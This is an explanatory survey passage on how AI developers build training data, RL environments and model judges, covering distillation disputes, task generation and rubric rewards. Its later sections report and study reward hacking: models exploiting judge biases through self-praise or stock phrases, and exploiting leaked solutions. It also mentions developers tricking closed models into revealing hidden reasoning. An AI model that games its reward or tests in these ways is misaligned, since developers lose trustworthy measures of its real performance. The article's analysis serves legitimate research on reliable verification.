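
### Teaching without a better teacher

A developer with the world's strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. The developer can instead train specialist models as teachers, as DeepSeek and NVIDIA did, or use on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with a useful hint added to its prompt.

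Lambert describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did this for Composer 2.5, a model it built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A judge checked the model's attempts for common mistakes from a list and inserted a hint into the text where it found one. The hint changed which next tokens the model preferred, and training moved the model towards those preferences when the hint was absent. The method works because the hint contains information that the model wasn't using, so it depends on a judge that can spot the mistake.

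### Teachers that belong to someone else

All these on-policy methods need the teacher's probabilities. A customer of a closed model usually gets only its text, and the teacher's and student's tokenizers may not match. That generally leaves rejection sampling and imitation.

Closed services have also stopped showing the full reasoning behind an answer, which is the part that developers of reasoning models most want to copy. According to Lambert, this has led developers to use open models more often, since anyone who runs one can read all its reasoning, and to try more aggressively to trick closed models into revealing theirs. The hidden reasoning may be partly why NVIDIA relied on open models for Ultra's training data.

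Providers of closed models commonly forbid customers from using the output to train competing models. If the publisher of a dataset containing such output includes this restriction in the licence, it also applies to anyone who adds the data to a larger collection. If the publisher leaves it out, later users may never have agreed to it, and it is less clear what the original provider could enforce. A careful developer therefore needs to know which model wrote each part of a dataset, including parts that came from earlier projects.

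### The accusations of covert distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It said this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic calls distillation in general a legitimate method, but objects to competitors using it covertly to acquire its models' abilities.

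If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,500 tokens each, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would total 40 billion tokens. That is about 0.1 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro, but as much as NVIDIA used for SFT of its maths and science specialist. So covert distillation on this scale couldn't replace pretraining, but it could noticeably improve particular skills, even with the total divided among three companies.

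Anthropic also argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible, because a student trained on answers to programming questions will get few examples of refusals. But the student's developer can add safeguards later or leave them out, regardless of how the student acquired its abilities.

In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, in a letter describing the largest such campaign it had found. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. It quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry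 uses distillation.

In July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases of actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts companies' access to American technology.

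On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic said around the same time that it had disrupted campaigns from seven Chinese laboratories since February. China called the American claims "unfounded accusations", according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI.

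Reuters, as well as Anthropic and the US government, has provided evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. For the report in The Straits Times, it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, companies selling software that automates the work, and specialist staff who prepare the results for training smaller Chinese models. This shows that the practice is widespread, but not that all of it is covert or breaks a contract. Reuters also notes that distillation isn't illegal. EconoTimes points out that the published figures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

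American companies also use the outputs of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 among other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. NVIDIA took most of the outside help for Ultra from Chinese models. Chinese developers had released the models on NVIDIA's list for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic alleges fraud.

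### Where the dispute stood in late November 2026

Closed developers have tried to make copying harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes protections that Anthropic introduced in October. One stops customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation. Such edits had apparently helped some of them extract Claude's reasoning. Measures like this work only against people who query the model themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that some developers buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, and the provider has little chance of noticing.

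Zhou writes that by mid-October the US government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive new policy on it. Its next big measure was a set of rules, issued on 16 November, to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, as reported in Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting such chips in data centres in South-East Asia.

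The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the American government and American AI companies as clamping down on Chinese developers at the same time. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That forecast is about chips, so it doesn't measure how much Moonshot would lose if it could no longer learn from American models.

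## Building practice tasks and environments with models

Reinforcement learning (RL) can work without a teacher's answers, but it needs a large supply of tasks that a program or a judge can score. An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, also needs an environment to act in, such as a computer with a broken web server or a shop's order database. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), DeepSeek writes that it used no new algorithms in post-training and that all the substantive changes were in how it produced data and environments.

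*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) points out that benchmarks usually have a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, enough to test a model but far too few to train one. Developers therefore have models build training tasks.

### How a model builds a task

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes a system in which models do nearly all of this work. An agent called the synthesizer, here Z.ai's GLM-5.1, picks a subject and builds a small environment for it. For a day spa, it designed a database of services, therapists and appointments, and wrote short Python functions that a model in training can use as tools to list services and make bookings. It then wrote a request from a customer, Sarah, who wants a Swedish massage from any available therapist who does massage.

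The model also wrote a test and a reference solution. The test checks the database for a booking with Sarah's name and the right service. A program runs the test before and after carrying out the reference solution. The test has to fail the first time, because otherwise the task would already be done, and pass the second time, which shows that the task can be solved.

Next, a second model, the solver (Prime Intellect used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini), tries the task 20 times. If it succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time, the task becomes the easiest of five tiers. The synthesizer builds the harder tiers by adding conditions, records, useless tools or spelling mistakes, and revises each one until the solver's success rate is within a target range. By the last tier, the spa database had grown from 10 records to 184, and GPT-5-mini's success rate had fallen from 100 to 20 per cent. More than 1,000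 synthesizers ran in parallel for several days, with little supervision, and produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains.

Most projects follow similar steps from different starting points. In *Agent-World* (2026), an agent collected web data on a topic and organised it into a database. A single pass often produced a small, simple database, so the researchers had an agent expand each one repeatedly before writing tools for it.

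Many model-generated tasks are unusable. Zhang reports that Endless Terminals, a project that generates command-line tasks, had a strong model try each task 16 times and discarded any that the model never solved. This removed about half of the tasks that had survived earlier checks.

### Real code and invented worlds

Existing software is a good starting point for practice tasks because it often comes with tests. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes a method for making tasks by breaking working projects. Programs or language models alter the code, and a change becomes a task only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. The method produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on attempts at these tasks solved 40.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub bugs.

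To build coding environments for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek collected millions of reported problems and the code changes people had made to fix them. An agent then installed each project and the other software it needed. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any others.

| Kind of task | Number | World | Source of the prompt |
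|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | Real | Existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Existing material |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Invented | Written by models |

Models wrote about 64 per cent of DeepSeek's prompts, but only 5 per cent of the tasks used invented environments. DeepSeek wanted these tasks to be hard to solve but easy to check. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, while keeping to spending limits on the second day that depend on the price of the hotel. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but a short program can check whether a plan is valid.

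An agent built each of these worlds much as Prime Intellect's synthesizer did. Prime Intellect took the idea of gradually making a task harder from DeepSeek. The reference solution could use only the tools and could not read the database directly, so a model in training could in principle find it too. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. On a sample of 50 tasks, an experimental version of V3.2 succeeded 12 per cent of the time and the best closed model 62 per cent.

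It's unclear how much worse invented bugs are than real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) used the same training method to compare SWE-smith, which has invented bugs, with SWE-Gym, a smaller dataset of real ones. SWE-smith gave slightly worse results, and the researchers conclude that real-world data is inherently more effective. One comparison can't establish that, and they were introducing their own dataset built from real projects. But they could be right, since an altered line of code may well be easier to spot than a mistake that a programmer missed.

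### Why difficulty matters

GRPO, the rule that compares several attempts at one task, learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The table gives this chance for groups of eight, and for groups of 64.

| Success rate | Mixed results in 8 attempts | Mixed results in 64 attempts |
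|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 20% | 83% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

A developer can still use a very hard task by running more attempts at it. In 2026, Barber and Denain gathered views for the research organisation Epoch AI from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build RL environments. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Another suggestion was to drop a task once the success rate reaches about 70 per cent. At that rate, 94 per cent of groups of eight attempts still include both successes and failures, so the reason is presumably that the model will soon master the task and would learn more from a harder one.

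A solvable task can still be of little use for training. One that a model solves 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of passing DeepSeek's filter, but only an 8 per cent chance of producing both successes and failures in a group of eight attempts. Difficulty also depends on the model. GPT-5-mini solved Prime Intellect's hardest tier about 25 per cent of the time on average. GLM-5.1 averaged 79 per cent, and solved half of those tasks at least 98 per cent of the time. Prime Intellect acknowledges that GLM-5.1 has little left to learn from the collection, and plans to make harder tasks using a stronger solver.

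Twenty attempts also measure a task's success rate only roughly. A task with a true success rate of 50 per cent has about a one-in-four chance of scoring between 20 and 40 per cent. Since the synthesizer keeps revising a task until it scores within its target range, some tasks will get there by luck. This may be why the average success rates in the three hardest tiers were slightly above their target ranges.

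### Rewriting tasks to suit the learner

A developer can also rewrite a task that is too easy or too hard. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, measured how often a model solved each of their seed tasks, then chose among six kinds of rewrite. A rewrite could make the task harder, easier or just different, and could either stay with the same skill or move to a neighbouring one. The predicted success rate after rewriting is

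p_new = p_old + Δ × γ

where Δ is −0.25 for harder, +0.25 for easier and 0 for different, and γ is 1 for the same skill and 0.65 for a neighbouring one. Each option then gets the score

F = exp(−(p_new − 0.5)² / 0.08)

which is highest when the predicted success rate is 50 per cent. If a model already solves a task 80 per cent of the time, a harder version using the same skill has a predicted rate of 55 per cent and a score of 0.97. Moving to a neighbouring skill while making it harder scores 0.79, and keeping the difficulty the same scores 0.32. The researchers use an optimisation program to choose, but for a single task this mostly comes down to picking the highest score.

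A model then rewrites the request, files, reference solution, tests and software environment together, because if only the request changed, it might no longer match the tests. Wu and colleagues made 100 tasks this way and 100 with each of three fixed methods, then trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set.

| Source of the training tasks | tb-core | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
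|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 23.0 | 73.4 |
| Close variations on each seed | 43.2 | 24.1 | 74.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6 | 27.3 | 75.2 |
| Evol-Instruct, which makes tasks deeper or broader | 46.8 | 25.6 | 75.8 |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2 | 29.4 | 77.1 |

All four sets helped on all three tests, which is fairly good evidence for training on generated tasks, at least for this model. The evidence for choosing rewrites by success rate is weaker. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the lead of 2.1 points over the next-best method is about two tasks. The researchers also assumed the shifts of 0.25 instead of measuring them, and didn't run the same pipeline without the selection step.

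### Which tasks teach the most

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), from the OpenThoughts-Agent project, is the most systematic comparison of task sources. The researchers tested 95 ways of producing tasks. For each one, they used GLM-4.7 to generate 10,000 trajectories, then fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on them. The choice of tasks changed scores by up to 30 percentage points on a sample of SWE-bench Verified and by about 10 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

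Neither model-written nor human-written tasks were consistently better. The best sources included SWE-smith's artificial bugs, another set of synthetic coding issues, and questions that people had posted on two StackExchange forums, one about personal computers and one about the cryptocurrency Tezos. SWE-smith helped most with fixing bugs, while the personal computer questions helped most with using the command line. Mixing the best four to eight sources worked better than using only the top one.

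Having a model make the tasks harder, combine them or add constraints didn't improve results, but selecting tasks that took GPT-5 more tokens to answer added about 3 points. In a related result, according to Zhang, SWE-smith found that a task's difficulty rating predicted whether a model could solve it, but not how much training on it would help.

Near-duplicate questions were surprisingly useful. The Tezos source had only 997 questions, so a training set of 100,000 trajectories had to reuse them many times. Collecting more attempts at the same questions stopped helping at around 32,000 trajectories. But after the researchers had a model reword the Tezos questions into more than 21,000 versions, without adding any new problems, scores kept rising up to 100,000 trajectories. The researchers also collected more attempts at questions with longer answers, so the rewording may not account for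 the whole gain. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that rewritten web pages are better training text than repeated ones.

Raoof and colleagues compared eight task sources for RL, starting from a model already fine-tuned on worked attempts. Average accuracy varied by 7.6 points across the sources, compared with about 2 points between repeated runs of the same experiment. The best source was a surprisingly simple set of competitive-programming problems, recast as single Python functions with automatically generated tests. Although these problems didn't require the model to explore a large project, it learned from them to look around briefly, make a change and submit it, instead of repeating itself without making progress as it had before.

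The range of environments also matters. In Agent-World, according to Zhang, the average score roughly doubled as the number of environments grew from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off.

### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, a model sets problems and then trains by solving them. DeepSeek's synthetic environments come close to this, since versions of V3.2 both wrote the tasks and attempted them. A model can set problems it solves only 12 per cent of the time because the setter can start with something simple, add one condition at a time and write the solution as it goes, while the solver sees only the finished request.

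A developer can also train the setter. In GenEnv, a 2025 system that Zhang describes, one model creates tasks for another and earns the reward

R = exp(−β(p̂ − α)²)

where p̂ is the solver's measured success rate, α is a target of about 0.5, and β controls how quickly the reward falls away from the target. As the solver improves, its success rate on the old tasks rises above the target, so the setter has to write harder ones to keep its reward. A single model could play both parts.

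A broken test that passes attempts at random half of the time would meet this reward's target exactly. Almost every group of eight attempts would have mixed results, but the model would be learning from noise. The developer therefore needs to check that the reference solution passes every time and that wrong solutions fail. If the same model writes the tests and attempts the tasks, it may also build its misunderstanding of a rule into a test and then earn rewards for repeating it.

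Most current systems are designed more cautiously. Prime Intellect generated its tasks before training, and has left training the synthesizer for later. Agent-World does adjust its tasks during training. After each round, an agent identifies the environments where the model did worst and writes guidelines for new tasks. Zhang says that the model improved with every round, but that systems of this kind have mostly run for only a couple of rounds.

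### Simulated users, tools and worlds

Some tasks require the agent to talk with a person. In customer-service training, a language model usually plays the customer, who might want to return a pair of shoes. In τ²-bench, a benchmark that developers often imitate, the simulated customer can also take actions such as restarting a phone. If the simulated customer gives the wrong order number, the agent can fail even though it did everything right, and training will then discourage those correct actions. AutoForge, another system that Zhang covers, excludes attempts that failed because of the simulated customer.

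Tools are easier to get right, because a developer can usually write them as ordinary code connected to a database, so a booking made in the third step is still there in the tenth. A language model can instead generate each tool's responses without the developer having to build the tool, but it has to keep those responses consistent.

Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, took this further by having models simulate whole environments. Deshpande trained the simulators on 239,403 trajectories from nine environments, then used them to train small agents for three environments that weren't in the data. One simulator was an ordinary 27-billion-parameter language model, which writes from left to right. Another was an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, which starts with a masked passage and can fill in its words out of order,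 so it can use a detail late in the passage, such as a delivery date, when filling in an earlier one.

Practice in the simulated worlds improved agents' performance in the real environments. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, a 1.2-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 5.7 to 53.6 per cent. Agents trained with the diffusion simulator did better than those trained with the ordinary simulator in all nine combinations of agent and environment.

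This may be partly because the diffusion simulator produced more varied situations. About 35 per cent of its groups of attempts had identical rewards, compared with 47 per cent for the ordinary simulator. The diffusion simulator also made things up less often. It referred to objects or records that didn't exist in 3.9 per cent of turns, compared with 8.7 per cent for the ordinary one.

Mistakes also became more common as an attempt went on. In the first five turns, the diffusion simulator passed 96.8 per cent of checks on whether the world was still consistent. After turn 25, it passed 91.7 per cent, and the ordinary simulator passed 89.4 per cent. Even if the failure rate stayed at 3.2 per cent per turn and failures were independent, fewer than half of 25-turn attempts would have no failures.

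An agent can learn bad habits from a simulator's mistakes. Human reviewers noticed that after one tool error, the diffusion simulator tended to produce more errors. An agent that practised in it might learn to give up on a tool after a single failure. On impossible tasks, the simulator kept generating plausible new situations. Deshpande considers this useful for exploration, but it could also prevent an agent from learning when to stop.

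A world built from ordinary code can be consistent and still unrealistic. In Prime Intellect's hardest spa task, a pregnant customer asks for a soft massage. The database lists the prenatal massage as medium pressure, so the correct answer is a couples massage. GLM-5.1 usually booked the prenatal one and failed. Prime Intellect treats this as a failure to check the data, and checking data is a reasonable thing to teach. But in a real spa the medium-pressure listing might well be a mistake, and a model trained on many such tasks could learn to trust a database even when its entries make little sense.

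The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, while measures of its diversity, complexity and realism remain under-researched.

### When the test is wrong

Suppose a test rejects a share f of correct attempts and accepts a share a of wrong ones. With a reliable test, correct work earns 1 more than wrong work. With this one, the average difference is

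1 − f − a

A test used in training might give a reward of 1 to attempts it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. If it rejects 20 per cent of correct attempts and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong attempts falls from 1 to 0.7. Random errors like these mostly slow learning down, but consistent errors are worse because the model can learn to exploit them.

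A test often rejects good work because it checks something that wasn't in the request. One of the spa tasks may be an example. Prime Intellect says the task has a $195 budget and doesn't let the customer have the same therapist or room twice. But the request it prints has a $200 budget and no rule about reusing therapists or rooms. This could just be a mistake in the write-up, but if the test follows the description, it will fail some bookings that fully meet the customer's request.

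Other tests are too lenient. The test for Sarah's massage checks only that a suitable booking exists, so a model that booked her with every available massage therapist would also pass. Running the reference solution can't reveal this fault, because a lenient test still passes a correct solution.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of an environment is resistance to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model might look up a published solution, or find the fix in later versions of the code that the developer forgot to remove. If one attempt in a group of eight does this and the seven honest ones fail, GRPO reinforces the shortcut and discourages the other seven. One founder said that making a task secure takes many rounds of checking.

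Filtering for difficulty can make the problem worse, because tasks with unfair tests have low success rates, just as hard tasks do. If 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks had tests that reject most correct work and another 100 were fair but very hard, a filter for low success rates would select all 150. A third of the selected tasks would then be faulty, compared with 5 per cent of the original set. DeepSeek faced this risk when it kept only the search questions that several answering agents had all got wrong, since a wrong reference answer would cause correct answers to be marked wrong. It therefore had another agent search for evidence that each reference answer was right.

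Training tasks may also overlap with the tests that developers use to measure progress. According to Zhang, most projects take only rough precautions, such as excluding a few code projects, and rarely check for tasks that are similar in meaning. High scores on generated tasks are also weak evidence of improvement on other tests. Endless Terminals produced large gains on its own tasks but little improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.0, unless the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked attempts.

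### What developers still buy from people

Generated tasks can be very cheap. Envs-FORGE used under 30,000 tokens for each task it kept. Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices said a bought task costs $200 to $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a collection as big as Prime Intellect's would cost between $0.9 million and $9 million. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack.

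A task often costs less to buy than to use. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during RL. A broken $200 task could therefore waste twelve times its price, so it makes sense to pay more for one that works. Several interviewees said that the best task writers know a profession well and have used current models enough to know where they fail. Demand is growing for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, where a developer's own engineers may not know what a good result looks like.

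People can also check a task independently of the models. If a model never solves it, a person who hasn't seen the solution can try it to find out whether it is difficult or impossible. Models can produce convincing but faulty environments very quickly. One researcher complained that many companies use AI to generate website copies that are too buggy to be useful for training.

One founder said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Established data companies charge partly for this supervision and partly for putting many people on a project quickly. Buyers may still end up with model-written tasks. One researcher said it was hard to make sure that contractors weren't using language models.

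## Judging answers that no program can check

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a medical explanation is clear. Hard verification relies on running code or exact comparison, so it doesn't work for such tasks. Developers instead use soft verification, in which a model reads the answer and scores it.

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in ordinary grading. A teacher who overrates long essays gives a few pupils better marks than they deserve, but when a judge in reinforcement learning (RL) overrates long answers, every training step pushes the model towards longer answers.

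### Four kinds of judge

The oldest kind of AI judge is the scalar reward model, such as the one OpenAI trained on contractors' rankings for InstructGPT. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. It takes little compute because it generates no text, but nobody can see why one answer scored 2.1 and another 1.4.

A pairwise judge reads two answers and picks the better one. A good general-purpose model can do this given only instructions, and comparing two answers is often easier than scoring a single answer on a ten-point scale. A rubric judge gets a list of criteria and decides whether an answer meets each one.

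A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and developers usually train it specifically to judge answers. It can compare pairs of answers or follow a rubric, so the categories overlap.

| Judge | Input | Output | Training data | Work for 16 answers to one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt, one answer | A number | Many preferences from people or models | 16 readings, no writing |
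| Pairwise judge | Prompt, two answers | The better answer | Often none of its own | Up to 120 comparisons |
| Rubric judge | Prompt, one answer, criteria | A mark for each criterion | Often none of its own, but every prompt needs a rubric | 16 readings, with short verdicts |
| Generative reward model | Prompt, one or more answers, sometimes principles or a rubric | Reasoning, then a score or choice | Examples with known verdicts | As for pairs or rubrics, plus the written reasoning |

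Suppose a group has 16 answers, each 1,000 tokens long. A scalar model reads 16,000 tokens to score them all, and a pairwise judge that compares every pair reads 240,000. A generative reward model that judges each answer separately and writes 1,000 tokens about it reads 16,000 tokens and writes another 16,000. The writing takes much longer than the reading because a model has to write tokens one after another.

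*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan et al., 2026) describes the usual way to train a generative reward model. The judge reads two answers, writes a critique and names a winner. It earns a reward of 1 if its choice matches the known label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO trains the judge on these rewards. The reward depends only on the verdict, and a judge that guesses between two answers is right half of the time, so RL will often reinforce a bad critique that happened to end in the right choice.

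Training a judge in one field can also lower its accuracy in another. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on maths, its accuracy on safety questions fell from 71.9 to 68.9 per cent. Further training on code and then safety raised its safety accuracy to 82.2 per cent but lowered its maths accuracy from 96.4 to 92.6 per cent. To address this, they merged specialist judges by on-policy distillation, as DeepSeek and NVIDIA do with other skills. Average accuracy was about 5 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with mixed training.

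### How Constitutional AI replaced human labels

Training on AI feedback goes back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022. Its human guidance on harmlessness consisted of 16 short principles and some worked examples.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered a prompt meant to draw out something harmful, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model's first answer might recommend an app. Anthropic then instructed the model to criticise its answer against one principle and rewrite it to fix the problem. The rewritten version would say that getting into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The model criticised and rewrote its answer four times for each prompt, with a principle drawn at random each time. Anthropic fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones. People wrote 42,496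 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335.

Bai and colleagues found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Larger models did about as well when told to revise without a critique.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model chose between them in a multiple-choice question. One principle asked which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label came from the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two options:

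p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75 in favour of A. These graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1, probably because they recorded how sure the model was. When the feedback model reasoned aloud before choosing, its labels were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and training on them produced more extreme answers. Anthropic got better results by limiting those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

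Anthropic trained a scalar reward model on 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The reward model supplied the scores during RL, so the feedback model was used only before RL started.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than ones trained on human labels for harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the older human labels had probably rewarded evasive refusals, while the workers in this test were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. The experiment still shows that a model can apply a written principle well enough to replace a large labelling project, and that a developer can change the principle without rehiring the labellers.

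It also produced an early case of reward hacking. With too much training, the model began adding stock phrases of comfort to most of its answers to harmful prompts, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for" even when someone had asked whether one race was superior to another.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Anthropic's principles applied to every prompt. In newer work, developers often write a separate rubric for each one. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

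r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

If three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, an answer that misses only the second scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Dividing by the total weight puts the scores for all prompts on the same scale, however many criteria each prompt has. If the only criterion is "matches the known answer", the method reduces to hard verification.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about medicine and science. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, usually from a reference answer, averaging 7.5 criteria per question. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, judged 16 attempts at each prompt. The table shows results on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

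| How the model was trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without RL | 20.4% |
| RL on the judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| RL on an overall mark, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| RL with model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL with physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL with model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about 8 points, and the two together raised it by 12. Rubrics written by a model that had seen a good answer were about as useful as the physicians' rubrics. People still supplied the expert knowledge, but as answers, which many datasets already contain.

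All three rubric results in the table come from a looser version of the method, in which the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up the weights. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better in general, though it makes it harder to tell which criterion an answer failed.

GPT-4o-mini was used both to reward the models in training and to grade them afterwards. A model that had learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly would therefore also score better on the test. The scores can't show how much of the gain comes from better medical answers, which later studies set out to measure.

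### Who writes the rubrics, and what goes wrong

Gunjal and colleagues also had six models write rubrics without reference answers. Training on these rubrics gave HealthBench scores between 31.1 and 34.2 per cent, depending on which model wrote them. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics, access to reference answers raised the score from 32.4 to 35.9 per cent, slightly more than the difference between the highest and lowest scores across the six writers.

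A reference answer doesn't prevent every mistake. One of the published science questions is about how "immulcifiers", probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The rubric repeats the word and gives credit for explaining what immulcifiers do. Under the paper's fixed weights, that criterion is worth about 13 per cent of the total, so an answer that pointed out the error could score lower than one that treated the word as real.

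Model-written rubrics also tend to be too generous. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for agents, compared rubrics from three models with a version revised by people, using 200 training examples. The revised version was generally stricter, mainly because people tightened criteria that were vague or easy to meet. GPT-5.1's rubrics came closest, differing by 0.115 on average. Its own repeated attempts differed from one another by about as much (0.120), so much of the gap could be ordinary variation between attempts.

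### How a model learns to please its judge

It's difficult to study reward hacking with a real judge, because nobody knows all its biases or the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias themselves. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

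reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Hacking begins when the bonus starts to spread through high-scoring answers and the two scores pull apart.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model found and exploited the bias in six of eight experiments. The table shows the instruction-following runs in which this happened, along with two comparisons. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which another model compares pairs of answers.

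| Bias planted in the judge | Step when hacking began | Following instructions | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL at all | – | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| None | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Particular words | 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Particular format | 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The self-praising model had become the worst at following instructions, yet it had the highest Arena-Hard score. Its lead was too small to mean much, but a developer relying on that benchmark would have seen no sign of this problem. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores to answers with some of the same habits.

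The timing seems to depend on how often the favoured feature appears in good answers. Early in training, the odds of finding the chosen words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, while the odds of finding self-praise were 0.53 times as high. Ordinary training therefore spread the words at first and worked against self-praise. This pattern comes from only six runs. Two experiments showed no hacking, probably because the model hardly ever produced the favoured feature.

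A bonus of 0.5 is large, but GRPO can amplify a much smaller one. Suppose seven answers score 0.6, and an eighth is worse but gets 1.0 because of the bonus. The eighth answer's advantage is +2.65. GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group, so the advantage would be the same if the bonus had lifted the score only to 0.61. When the other answers are tied, even a slight bias in the judge is enough to determine what the model learns.

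### Unplanted biases

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the errors that judges make on their own. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. For comparison, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

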